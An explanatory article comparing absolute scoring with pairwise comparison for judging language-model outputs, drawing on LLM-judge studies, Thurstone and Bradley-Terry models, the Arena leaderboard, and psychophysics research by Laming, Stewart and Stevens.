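# Comparative and absolute judgment of model outputs

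## Scoring one output or comparing two

In absolute judgment, a judge looks at one thing and gives it a score, while in comparative judgment, the judge looks at two things and picks the better one. Psychologists were already comparing the two methods in the 1920s, using handwriting samples and lifted weights. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face the same choice when they evaluate outputs. Their judge may be a person or another language model, called an "LLM judge". Most researchers consider comparison more reliable, and much of the training and ranking of language models is based on that belief.

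Scoring two outputs separately and comparing them side by side can lead to opposite conclusions about which is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, gave a small language model a passage about the video game series Age of Empires and asked it what Age of Empires is. One answer condensed the passage, and another copied it almost word for word. Three people scored the condensed answer 4, 6 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The copied answer got 2, 6 and 4, and the person who gave the 2 objected that it "simply copies the input". The condensed answer therefore averaged 5 and the copied one 4. Three other people saw the answers side by side, and all three chose the copied one because it had more detail.

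The scorers seem to have judged each answer against the task, while the people comparing focused on the differences between the two answers. But with only three people per answer, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The larger data set from the same experiment is more informative. Bansal and colleagues turned each pair of scores into a verdict (the higher score wins, equal scores tie) and checked it against a direct choice between the same two answers, in which the judge could also answer "equal".

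| Judge | Same verdict | Tie under one method only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (500 pairs) | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (about 42,000 pairs) | 42.0% | 49.1% | 8.9% |

Scores and choices disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, mostly because one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Some of the remaining disagreement is ordinary disagreement between people. When a fourth person compared the same pairs directly as three others had, that person's choice matched the majority only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side had answered "equal". The pairs were also hard to judge because all the answers to a prompt came from the same model.

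*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had the same judge score answers from many different models and also choose between them in pairs. Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a 5-point scale conflicted with its direct choices on 23.32% of pairs, counting it as a conflict when only one method gave a tie. This lower figure fits with *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which argues that the gap between two outputs affects both how consistent an LLM judge is and how often it disagrees with humans. Many of the conflicts involve pairs so close that their order hardly matters to a ranking.

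A direct comparison can also produce a winner only because the judge has to pick one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two sets of answers on a 10-point scale. The mean gap between the sets was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither gap was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when they had to compare the answers, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, they often changed their pick when asked again.

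### The terms

An absolute score, or pointwise score, is a number that a judge gives to one output on its own. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs is better, and some versions allow a tie. A ranking puts several outputs in order, either by sorting their scores or by combining many comparisons.

Scores are meant to be cardinal data, which record how much better one output is than another, while a single comparison is ordinal and records only which is better. One prompt in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues asked for Manchester United's leading goal scorer. All three scorers gave the correct answer 7 and the wrong answer 1. The three people who compared the answers were also unanimous, as they were about Age of Empires. The comparisons thus gave the same result, three votes to none, for a six-point gap and for a one-point gap in the other direction.

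A judgment is absolute if the judge sees one output and comparative if it sees two, even when the verdict is a number. For example, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a prompt that shows an LLM judge two answers and instructs it to compare them first, then rate each from 1 to 9.

Both formats assume that each output has a latent quality, which nobody observes directly and which scores and comparisons reflect with error. The error can take two different forms, so measurement theory has a separate term for each.

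### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same outputs agree. Validity is how far judgments track the quality they are supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these concepts to LLM judges and splits validity into several questions, including whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of the quality and whether it predicts other things that should follow from that quality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the standard position that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. It is necessary because verdicts that vary at random cannot track anything. It is not enough because a judge who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly reliable but may be measuring only length.

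The psychologist Louis Thurstone similarly argued in *The Measurement of Value* that a person's words and actions on a controversial issue can agree entirely and still both be "dead wrong" as signs of their attitude.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge whose verdict never changes to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, and they measure how close real LLM judges come to this. They had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed how far the claim overreached, for instance by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins. Human annotators confirmed the direction of these changes. With the judges' cut-offs set so that all were about equally steady, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5%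 of wording changes, as they should, but moved after only 31.9% of changes in substance. A test of stability alone would have missed this second problem.

Agreement between judges has the same limit, because judges can agree on an answer that breaks the instructions. Another task in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues called for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named two people once each. One answer was a rambling story that broke nearly every one of these rules. It scored 2 out of 7, and the other answer scored 4. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, though their preference probably didn't follow the instructions. One of them found the other answer "kind of boring in comparison".

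A reliability figure for a judge also depends on the answers it scored, so figures from different sets of outputs are not directly comparable. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. A common coefficient of internal consistency, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.52 for the judge's marks and also 0.52 for error-free marks of the same answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

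### Two models of a comparison

Most later work builds on the model Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). The model starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times does not always choose the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen makes varies from one look to the next.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the steps are these. Output A has latent quality $q_A$, and each look at it yields an impression drawn from a normal distribution with mean $q_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Output B works the same way around $q_B$, with the same $\sigma$ and independent errors. The judge picks whichever output makes the better impression at that moment. The difference between the two impressions then has mean $q_A - q_B$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$, so its standard deviation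 is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. A wins whenever the difference is positive:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The general form of the law allows the two outputs to have different spreads and their errors to be correlated, as when a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both.

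The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

For a quality gap of 1, Thurstone's formula with $\sigma = 1$ gives $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.707)$, or about 0.76, and Bradley-Terry gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Most of the difference comes from the units. With the quality scale suitably stretched, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.01. People usually choose between them for convenience, and the logistic form is now standard in machine learning.

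Researchers mostly use these formulas to estimate the gap between A and B from how often A beats B. If A wins 76% of the time, Thurstone's formula gives a gap of 1. Enough verdicts about which output is better can therefore give distances as well as an order, and the distances come from the judges' inconsistency. If every judge chose A every time, the data would show that A is better but would put no upper limit on the gap.

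The formulas cannot determine a zero point because both contain only the difference $q_A - q_B$. Adding the same number to both qualities leaves this difference and every predicted probability unchanged, so qualities of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as 101 and 100, or −99 and −100. Two superb answers can therefore produce the same data as two useless ones, and more comparisons within each pair will not show which pair is better. Thurstone acknowledged that the origin of the scale is arbitrary and that the investigator simply picks one specimen and sets its value to zero. Fixing a meaningful zero requires another kind of evidence, and Thurstone later reported a separate experiment to locate one on a scale of utility.

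Arena, the best-known ranking of language models, has this property. Visitors to its website compare models' answers and vote, and the votes determine the rankings on a public leaderboard. In the first week of September 2026, the top two models on its overall board stood at 1507 and 1505, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and rescale the Bradley-Terry model so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With a lead of 2 points, the first model should win 50.3% of its contests with the second. The model in twelfth place, at 1489, should win about 47% of its contests with the leader. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would not change these predictions. IT之家 cautions that the ratings reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability, and that ratings from different boards are not comparable.

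### Where developers use judgments

Whether the missing zero matters depends on what the judgment is for. Developers put judgments of outputs to four main uses.

A reward model learns from existing judgments to give new outputs a numerical reward. If the judgments are scores, the model learns to reproduce them. With comparisons, training usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula to push the preferred output's reward above the other's. The reward then guides the training of a language model or helps to select among its outputs.

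In best-of-n selection, a system samples n outputs for one prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest; Bansal and colleagues used 64. Only the order of outputs for the same prompt matters, so a judge that gives many of them equal scores is of little help. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5 gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, although its scale ran from 0 to 100.

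People also use judgments to rank whole models, as on the Arena leaderboard, and a ranking doesn't need a zero point either. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard.

The fourth use, deciding whether an output is good enough to send to a customer or merge into a codebase, does need an absolute score, because the better of two bad answers is still bad. A score with a pass mark addresses the question directly, but errors in one direction then do more harm. The judge that Zhu tested accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A pass mark applied to its scores would let through answers that should fail. The same leniency would do less harm in a comparison if it helped both answers equally.

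The literature contains four views of the two formats, some of which are compatible. The most radical is that every judgment is a comparison, so a person scoring a single output silently measures it against others seen or remembered. Psychophysicists in one tradition hold instead that people can assign meaningful numbers to what they perceive, one stimulus at a time. The statistical argument for comparison is that it cancels any error the two judgments share, such as a judge's general severity. Defenders of absolute scores reply that scores preserve information that comparisons lose, including how large a difference is and whether either output is acceptable.

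## The view that every judgment is a comparison

Donald Laming, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, has argued since the 1980s that people cannot judge how loud, long or good something is without comparing it with something else. "There is no absolute judgment", Laming wrote in *Human Judgment* (2004). "All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another." In *Autocorrelation in category judgement* (2023), Laming argued that people cannot judge differences or ratios between magnitudes absolutely either. If Laming is right, a teacher who gives an essay 6 out of 10 has implicitly compared it with the last essay, or with others remembered from past years.

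Most of the evidence comes from simple stimuli such as tones and lines, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can count the errors.

### Why people cannot name ten tones

An absolute identification experiment might use ten tones, numbered 1 to 10 from lowest to highest. The participant hears one tone at a time, says its number, and is then usually told the correct one. Neighboring tones are far enough apart that people almost never confuse two of them when those are the only two in the set. But people regularly confuse the same two tones when the set includes all ten.

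*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) collects half a century of such results. The usual measure is how much information, in bits, the answers carry about the stimuli. Perfect naming of two equally common tones carries one bit, four tones two bits and eight tones three bits, so a limit of $b$ bits is equivalent to naming $2^b$ tones perfectly. Two experiments put the limit for the frequency of a tone at 2.3 bits, or about 4.9 tones. The limit for the saltiness of a solution was 1.7 bits, or about 3.2 levels of saltiness.

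| What people had to identify | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9–2.2 | 4–5 |
| Frequency of a tone | 1.6–2.3 | 3–5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5–8 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 9–11 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8–4.5 | 7–23 |

The equivalents describe total information. A person who hears ten tones makes mistakes across the set, rather than naming five perfectly and missing the rest. Adding tones doesn't raise that total. When Stewart and colleagues spaced tones 6% apart in frequency, the answers carried 1.26 bits whether the set had six, eight or ten tones.

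Moving the tones further apart also hardly helps once people can tell neighbors apart. With ten tones, doubling the spacing to 12% raised the information only from 1.26 to 1.41 bits, and it was still 1.41 in another experiment with 25% spacing. This is hard to explain if the difficulty is in hearing the tones. Someone with a blurred but stable impression of each tone, and fixed mental boundaries between the numbers, should make fewer mistakes as the tones move apart. Stewart and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty is in turning an impression into an answer.

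Laming proposed in 1984 that people can only place an item in one of five grades relative to the one before: much less, less, equal, more or much more. Five grades carry at most 2.3 bits, which matches the limit for tone frequency. But the limits for hue and angle are higher, so five grades cannot fully explain those limits. Angles may be easier because people can compare any line with the horizontal and the vertical.

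### How the last item affects the next answer

People identify the lowest and highest tones most accurately and the middle ones least accurately, a pattern called the bow effect. This is partly because the tones at the ends have neighbors on only one side, so people can miss them in only one direction. The bow shrinks greatly when researchers correct for this, so it does little to support any particular theory.

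The order of the tones gives stronger evidence. After a loud tone, people tend to identify the next tone as louder than it is, which psychologists call assimilation. Tones further back usually have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. In Stewart and colleagues' main experiment, 100 of the 119 participants analyzed showed the bow, assimilation and contrast together.

In 2003, Stewart and Chater tested how the previous sound affects judgments of loudness, using eight levels, each played at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, but accuracy fell. This makes sense if people need the previous sound as a reference, because a hiss is a poor reference for the loudness of a tone. A defender of absolute judgment could treat such effects as a bias on top of a reliable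 absolute impression, but then weakening them should have made people more accurate.

People also do very well when they can work out the answer from the previous item. When a tone from a set of ten was repeated immediately, they named it correctly more than 98% of the time. They mistook the direction of a change, up or down, in only 1.2% of their answers. Laming draws on a related pattern in experiments where people gave numerical estimates of loudness. A person's successive estimates had a correlation of about 0.7 when a sound was repeated, but only 0.1 after a large change in loudness. So a person who overrates a sound will probably overrate it again if it comes next, as though they had copied the second number from the first.

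### The relative judgment model

Stewart and colleagues built these findings into a model in which people have no lasting memory of the tones. In the model, people name a tone using only how far it seems to be from the previous one and the number they were told for the previous one.

Let $S_n$ be the number of the current tone and $F_{n-1}$ the number that the participant saw as feedback on the last trial. The model starts from the difference between the two tones. Formally, this is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, but for evenly spaced tones it is simply proportional to the number of steps between them:

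$$D_n = S_n - S_{n-1}$$

Traces of earlier differences then contaminate this one. Their weights, $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ and so on, lie between 0 and 1 and shrink with age:

$$D_n^C = D_n + \alpha_1 D_{n-1} + \alpha_2 D_{n-2} + \dots$$

Finally, the person adds the result to the last feedback, with some noise:

$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{D_n^C}{\lambda} + \rho Z$$

Here $\lambda$ is the person's sense of how big one step is, and equals 1 if that sense is accurate. $Z$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The multiplier $\rho$ is the number of answers still possible. If the last tone was 4 and the new one sounds higher, only 5 to 10 are left, so $\rho$ is 6. The person then gives the whole number whose range contains $R_n$.

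Suppose the last three tones were 9, 4 and 7, and the participant has just seen that the second was a 4. The new tone is three steps higher, so without interference the answer would be 4 + 3 = 7. But the previous change was five steps down, and the weight $\alpha_1$ that best fits the main experiment is 0.112. Ignoring anything earlier, the perceived difference is therefore 3 + 0.112 × (−5) = 2.44, and with $\lambda = 1$ the answer centers on 6.44. The fitted $\sigma$ is 0.216, so with six possible answers the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The most likely answer is 6, which is one too low.

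That error is toward the 4 and away from the 9, which is assimilation and contrast in a single trial. With accurate feedback and $\lambda = 1$, collecting the terms for each tone shows why this happens in general:

$$R_n = S_n + \alpha_1 S_{n-1} - (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) S_{n-2} - (\alpha_2 - \alpha_3) S_{n-3} - \dots + \rho Z$$

Because the weights are smaller for older tones, the previous tone always has a positive sign and the earlier ones a negative sign. This change of sign is hard to explain with models that assume a stable memory of each tone.

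The multiplier $\rho$ explains the rest. Averaged over all possible preceding tones, it is 4.6 for tone 1 and 6.6 for tone 5, so answers in the middle are noisier. The noise depends on the number of possible answers, not on frequency, so spreading the tones out doesn't reduce it.

Stewart and colleagues then tested the model with false feedback. Nineteen students identified ten tones, and on 5% of trials the number they were shown afterward was off by one. If people base each answer on the last feedback, their next answer should be off by one too. Their answers shifted in that direction by 0.57 on average. Because the shift was less than 1, the result suggests that people also remembered something about earlier tones. False feedback had an effect even when it agreed with a wrong answer, which should not have happened if the students had assumed they had made a mistake and shifted all their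 labels.

Even memories from the day before can affect judgments. In experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Ward, the whole set of sounds became louder or softer from one day to the next, and people's answers leaned toward the previous day's numbering. Stewart and colleagues concede that it "may well be too strong" to say people have no lasting memory for magnitudes. They make the weaker claim that such memories are too poor to support identification or that people don't use them.

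People who score essays or chatbot answers are not told the right score after each one. In the model, people without this feedback build on their own last answer, so errors carry forward. In a simulation with ten tones, an answer carried 0.73 bits of information about the tone without feedback, compared with 1.23 bits with feedback. Without feedback, it also carried 0.82 bits about the person's previous answer. If people score texts in the same way, a score could depend as much on the scores before it as on the text.

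### Objections to the model

*Is absolute identification always relative?* (Brown, Marley and Lacouture, 2007) reports that one of the model's predictions fails. When item 10 follows item 1, nine answers are still possible, so the model's noise is large and accuracy should be low. But in an earlier experiment by Lacouture, in which people identified line lengths, accuracy was higher after the largest jumps. Other settings of the model fitted this result better but made new errors elsewhere. Brown and colleagues argued that the model gets the details wrong when it is made to fit the averages.

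Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007) that the problem was the model's settings, because they came from a summary graph. With settings estimated from each person's individual answers, the model predicted better accuracy after very large jumps, though still lower accuracy than people achieved. Stewart found the same pattern in three other data sets and improved the fit by assuming that people sometimes compare an item with the one two trials back. For example, a person given item 9, then 1, then 10 might judge the 10 against the 9.

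This repair narrows the disagreement. Stewart acknowledges that if people could compare an item with any earlier one, the model would become an exemplar model, one of its rivals, in which people compare each item with stored memories of the whole set. Exemplar models also involve comparison, so the remaining dispute is whether people compare an item mainly with the last one or with a longer memory.

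Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people to carry out the model's central step explicitly. Sixteen students saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and reported how many sizes longer or shorter each line was than the one before. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The students recognized a repeated line only 35% of the time, and they did no better than chance on the larger jumps. Guest and colleagues then added each reported jump to the number of the previous line, to see how well people could identify lines this way. The resulting answers were much less accurate than the ones people usually give. They also lacked the usual bow, in which accuracy is higher for lines at the ends of the range, and if anything were more accurate for lines in the middle.

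Guest and colleagues point out that the experiment differs from the model. The comparison in the model may be automatic, and people may not be able to report it on demand. The feedback also gave only the size of the jump, not the line's place in the set. But these differences don't easily explain why people so often missed an exact repetition. The result is a serious problem for a model that needs people to know how far apart two items are. It is less of a problem for Laming's version, which needs only judgments of "greater", "less" or "about the same", though the missed repetitions count against that too.

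In a companion experiment, people saw one line surrounded by all eight candidates and picked the match. They were more accurate than when they identified lines from memory, but still far from perfect, and their accuracy showed a similar bow. Guest and colleagues take this as a sign that people also identify an item by comparing it with a whole set held in memory. By their count, a hybrid model called SAMBA explained the most findings. It relies on a lasting memory of the two ends of the range, and it fitted one data set best if people replaced one end with the previous item on 62.5% of trials. The researchers considered this share too high, but the hybrid's success suggests that people use both lasting references and the previous item.

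### From tones to texts

The tones in these experiments differ in only one respect, but essays can differ in argument, style and accuracy at once, so the measured limits don't show that a marker can use only five grades. Sequence effects, though, seem to extend beyond tones. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* presents evidence of them in ratings of attractive faces and pleasant ringtones, and describes an experiment in which a high rating for sweetness raised the next rating. *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties* (2018) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found assimilation in essay ratings.

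An LLM judge that scores each output in a fresh conversation cannot show these sequence effects, because it does not see the previous outputs. Its training and prompt may still give it something to compare each output with.

Comparative judgment is a method in education that builds scores from many pairwise comparisons of students' work. Its advocates often cite Thurstone and Laming as proof that people are better at comparing than at judging each piece on its own. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, call this use of psychology superficial and point out that advocates rarely cite anyone else and seldom examine the evidence critically.

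They also say that advocates quote only the first half of Laming's thesis, that all judgments are comparisons. The second half is that they are "little better than ordinal". Much of *Human Judgment* is about how badly people judge, and Laming believed that exams should stick to questions with objectively right answers. So Laming ranks comparison above absolute judgment, but gives little reason to trust either when people mark essays.

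Thurstone's support for this view is also limited because his studies used items like handwriting samples and short statements, which a person can take in almost at once. With two long texts, a judge must remember the first while reading the second. Kelly and colleagues cite the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's warning that judges may then fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

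*The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) responds to a different part of the critique, Kelly and colleagues' charge that advocates treat comparative judgment as valid by definition because it pools experts' views. Jones and Inglis agree that this argument would be weak but deny having made it. They point to their own tests of the method, in which comparative scores mostly agreed with marks, grades and other tests of the same skill. In some of these studies, secondary students' comparative scores in mathematics tracked their numeracy but not their writing ability, while primary students' scores tracked both. These results are evidence that the method can work in mathematics, but they don't address whether the psychology explains why.

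Jones took up that question in a later paper, *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, which describes Thurstone's law as the principle that people are poor at absolute judgments and good at relative ones. But Thurstone's formula has no term for absolute judgments, so it cannot show that they are worse. Jones also cites an experiment in which secondary school students assessed each other's work. Agreement between assessors, measured as a correlation, was −0.02 for absolute judgments and 0.86 for comparative ones. However, comparative scores combine many separate choices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing.

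### Why a side-by-side choice need not be more accurate

If Laming is right that every judgment is a comparison, then scoring is a comparison too. The scorer compares the text with the last one or with a remembered standard, while a judge in a pairwise comparison can see the other text. Kelly and colleagues therefore redefine a comparative judgment as one where the other item is specified and presented. Laming's view doesn't by itself show that people judge better when they see two items side by side. The case for comparative judgment also depends on a visible item being a better reference than a remembered one.

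For simple stimuli, this premise has good support. Memory for pitch fades within a trial, and people matched lines more accurately when all the candidates were on the screen. But whether a reference helps also depends on the question. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* describes ten objects ordered from smallest to largest, with the first five in category A and the rest in category B. A person who has just learned that object 4 is an A can infer that object 3, which is smaller, is also an A. If object 5 follows object 2, though, the person knows only that it is larger than an A, so it could belong to either category. Stewart had found this pattern in an earlier experiment with Brown, in which people sorted tones accurately only when comparison with a recent tone determined the category. Similarly, knowing that a chatbot's answer is better than another shows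 that it is good enough only if the other answer is known to be good enough.

Seeing another answer can also change what the judge pays attention to, as seems to have happened to the people who compared the two Age of Empires answers. If judgments depend on context, the other answer in a pair is part of that context and can bias the verdict, just as the previous essay can affect a score.

One remedy is to choose the reference deliberately. Jones describes a New Zealand study in which researchers mixed scripts from known grade boundaries with the students' work. Judges compared all the scripts in pairs, choosing the better one each time, and the boundary scripts' scores became the grade cut-offs. The known scripts gave the scale fixed points that comparisons alone cannot provide.

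## The view that people can put numbers on what they perceive

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, held nearly the opposite view to Laming's. He believed that people can report the strength of a sensation directly as a number, and that researchers can take the number literally. If a listener calls one sound 10 and another 20, the second seems twice as loud to that listener. If people can also do this with the quality of an essay or a chatbot's answer, their scores are cardinal data, as intended.

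### How magnitude estimation works

Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, described two versions of a method called magnitude estimation. In one, the experimenter plays a tone and tells the listener that its loudness is 10, a number called the modulus. The experimenter then plays other tones, and the listener gives each a number in proportion to how loud it seems, so a tone that seems half as loud gets a 5. In the other, the experimenter gives no modulus and listeners start from any number they like.

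Without a modulus, two people can use very different numbers and still agree about ratios. One might call a tone 200 and a louder one 500, while another calls the same tones 10 and 25. Both think the second tone is 2.5 times as loud. Stevens advised researchers to take the median of people's answers, since nothing limits how far one person's numbers can be from everyone else's.

The combined numbers tend to follow a simple rule, known as Stevens's power law:

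$$\psi = kI^a$$

Here $I$ is the physical intensity of the stimulus, $\psi$ is how intense it seems, and $k$ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent $a$ differs from one kind of sensation to another. *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law*, a university teaching table, gives 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light seen in the dark. The effect of doubling the light is then

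$$\frac{\psi(2I)}{\psi(I)} = \frac{k(2I)^{0.33}}{kI^{0.33}} = 2^{0.33} \approx 1.26$$

If the first light is a 10, a light with twice the intensity should get about 12.6, and it takes about eight times the intensity to reach 20. The exponent for the length of a line is 1, so a line twice as long gets a 20. For the sweetness of sugar water it is 1.3, so doubling the sugar raises a 10 to 24.6.

Before Stevens, psychologists mostly relied on a law that Gustav Fechner published in 1860, in which each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. In Stevens's law, each doubling multiplies the sensation by the same factor. Stevens reported that his law held for at least 16 kinds of sensation, including loudness, heaviness and electric shock.

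Some of the evidence didn't require people to use numbers. In one experiment, people saw two lights and adjusted two sounds until the ratio between the sounds' loudness seemed to match the ratio between the lights' brightness. They set the sounds to about the same physical ratio as the lights. The power law predicts this if brightness and loudness have similar exponents, and magnitude estimation had put both at about 0.3.

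### Stevens's objection to measuring by comparison

Stevens also objected to Thurstone's way of getting distances from comparisons. In the simplest version of that method, impressions of every item have the same spread, but Stevens thought that for sensations like loudness the spread grows as the sensation gets stronger.

Suppose one pair of sounds has loudness 10 and 11, and another has 100 and 110. If the variability of people's impressions grows in proportion to loudness, they will misjudge which sound is louder about equally often in each pair. Thurstone's formula then gives both pairs the same gap, although the second gap is ten times as large. Stevens concluded that comparisons of this kind may space items by equal ratios when the researcher wants equal differences.

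This objection affects only the distances between items, not their order. It also requires another way to know the true distances. Stevens used magnitude estimation, so his argument depends on how accurate the numbers people give are.

### Does "twice as loud" mean twice?

Stevens's method assumes that people's numbers obey arithmetic, and the mathematician Louis Narens worked out in 1996 how to test this. Suppose a listener who is asked to make a sound "twice as loud" actually multiplies its loudness by some factor $f(2)$, and uses $f(3)$ for "three times as loud". Doubling and then tripling a sound should then have the same result as tripling and then doubling it:

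$$f(2) \times f(3) = f(3) \times f(2)$$

This property, commutativity, can hold even if the listener's "twice" is really 1.7 times, as long as it is always 1.7. Taking the numbers literally requires a stricter property called multiplicativity, in which doubling and then tripling matches a single request for "six times as loud":

$$f(2) \times f(3) = f(6)$$

Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021), in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, tested commutativity and multiplicativity across two senses. Twenty people heard a burst of noise and saw a gray square. A participant might make the square twice as bright as the noise was loud, then make the noise three times as loud as that square was bright. If commutativity holds, using the ratios in the other order ends at the same sound level. Commutativity failed in 7 of 40 tests, where about 4 failures would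 be expected by chance. Multiplicativity failed in 17 of 40.

Ellermeier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on loudness alone in which the contrast was sharper. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. Most listeners who doubled the loudness of a tone and then tripled the result ended about 5 decibels above their own setting for "six times as loud". On average, they also ended above their setting for "seven times as loud".

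In the experiment with noise and squares, the error usually went the other way, and "six times" came out too high. The error depends on the task, so a researcher can't fix people's numbers with one standard correction.

Commutativity is also weaker evidence for ratios than it first appears. People who treat "twice" and "three times" as instructions to add a little or a little more will pass the test too, since 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. Psychologists have long debated whether people can tell perceived ratios from perceived differences. In one experiment that Ellermeier and colleagues describe, six listeners combined the two kinds of instruction, making a tone some number of times as loud and adding a fixed step of loudness. The order should matter if listeners are doing real arithmetic, because doubling 10 and then adding 5 gives 25, while adding 5 and then doubling gives 30. But the order made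 a reliable difference in only 6 of 24 conditions.

Ellermeier and colleagues, following Narens, conclude that people have an internal ratio scale and use it for both tasks. They reject the simpler reading that people only judge differences. But on either reading, a person who answers 20 doesn't reliably perceive twice as much as when they answer 10.

### Why the numbers go wrong

In *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021) traced part of the problem to the response scale. If the reference light is a 10, every darker light has to fit between 0 and 10, while brighter lights can have any number above 10. A light one-tenth as bright should get a 1 and a light ten times as bright should get a 100. Both differ from the reference by a factor of ten, but the first is 9 points away and the second is 90. Mertens and colleagues suspected that people think in points,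 so they give very low numbers to dim lights but avoid very high numbers for bright ones.

In a test of this, some participants first said whether a color patch was more or less intense than the reference, then how much more or less, always using numbers above 10. A patch half as red as the reference would get a 20, for "twice as weak". The least red patch had an average rating of 0.137 with the usual method and the equivalent of 3.808 with the new one, about 28 times as high.

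Results with the new method show that people can give the same patches very different numbers when only the way of answering changes. The exponents changed much less. For redness, the estimate was 1.99 with the usual method and 1.73 with the new one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. People still had to judge ratios with the new method, so the results don't show that judging ratios is no longer a problem for them.

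Exponents have varied more between laboratories. Mertens and colleagues cite a review that found exponents for loudness from 0.24 to 0.85. Doubling the stimulus would raise loudness by 18% at the low end and 80% at the high end. Another review attributed 30% of the variation in exponents to the range of stimuli researchers chose. Laming concluded that the power law comes from how experimenters get people to assign numbers and isn't part of perception itself.

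### Whether loudness has one scale

Stewart and Chater argued in *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes* that people may not apply the same scale to everything they judge. If they did, even a distorted scale would be useful. In addition to having people number tones and hisses, they had 32 students hear a tone in one ear and a hiss in the other and choose the louder. The test pairs were always the same medium tone and medium hiss. Students chose the hiss more often if the previous trial had paired a quiet tone with a loud hiss, and less often if it had paired a loud tone with a quiet hiss.

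People's judgment of each new sound was pulled toward the last sound of its own kind. If people stored loudness as a single quantity, the previous tone and hiss should have affected both new sounds equally. Stewart and Chater concluded that there may be no single scale of loudness separate from a sound's other features.

However, the effect nearly disappeared when the tone and hiss switched ears. Stewart and Chater inferred that it arises before the brain combines signals from the two ears. It may therefore reflect how the ear works more than how people judge loudness. Ellermeier and colleagues concluded the opposite from their own results, that people can place even loudness and brightness on a common scale. Their tests averaged over many trials in random order, which would hide much of each trial's influence on the next. People might have a common scale on average and still apply it inconsistently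 from moment to moment. A single score for one output would not benefit from the averaging.

### From sensations to sentences

Stevens distinguished between measuring sensations and grading objects. A psychologist who plays a tone wants to know how loud it seems, not how many decibels the listener thinks it has. A mill owner who hires someone to grade wool wants to learn about the wool rather than the grader's sensations. Stevens called such graders "two-legged meters" and noted that academic laboratories had given them little attention. People who score a language model's outputs are also grading objects, so their scores could be inaccurate even if sensation followed a consistent law.

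Grades also can't be checked against a physical measurement. Psychophysicists can plot people's numbers for loudness against the intensity of the sound, but no instrument measures how good a sentence is. Linguists nevertheless adopted magnitude estimation in the 1990s to study how acceptable sentences sound to native speakers. They hoped that letting people choose any number would capture finer distinctions than a yes-or-no question or a short scale.

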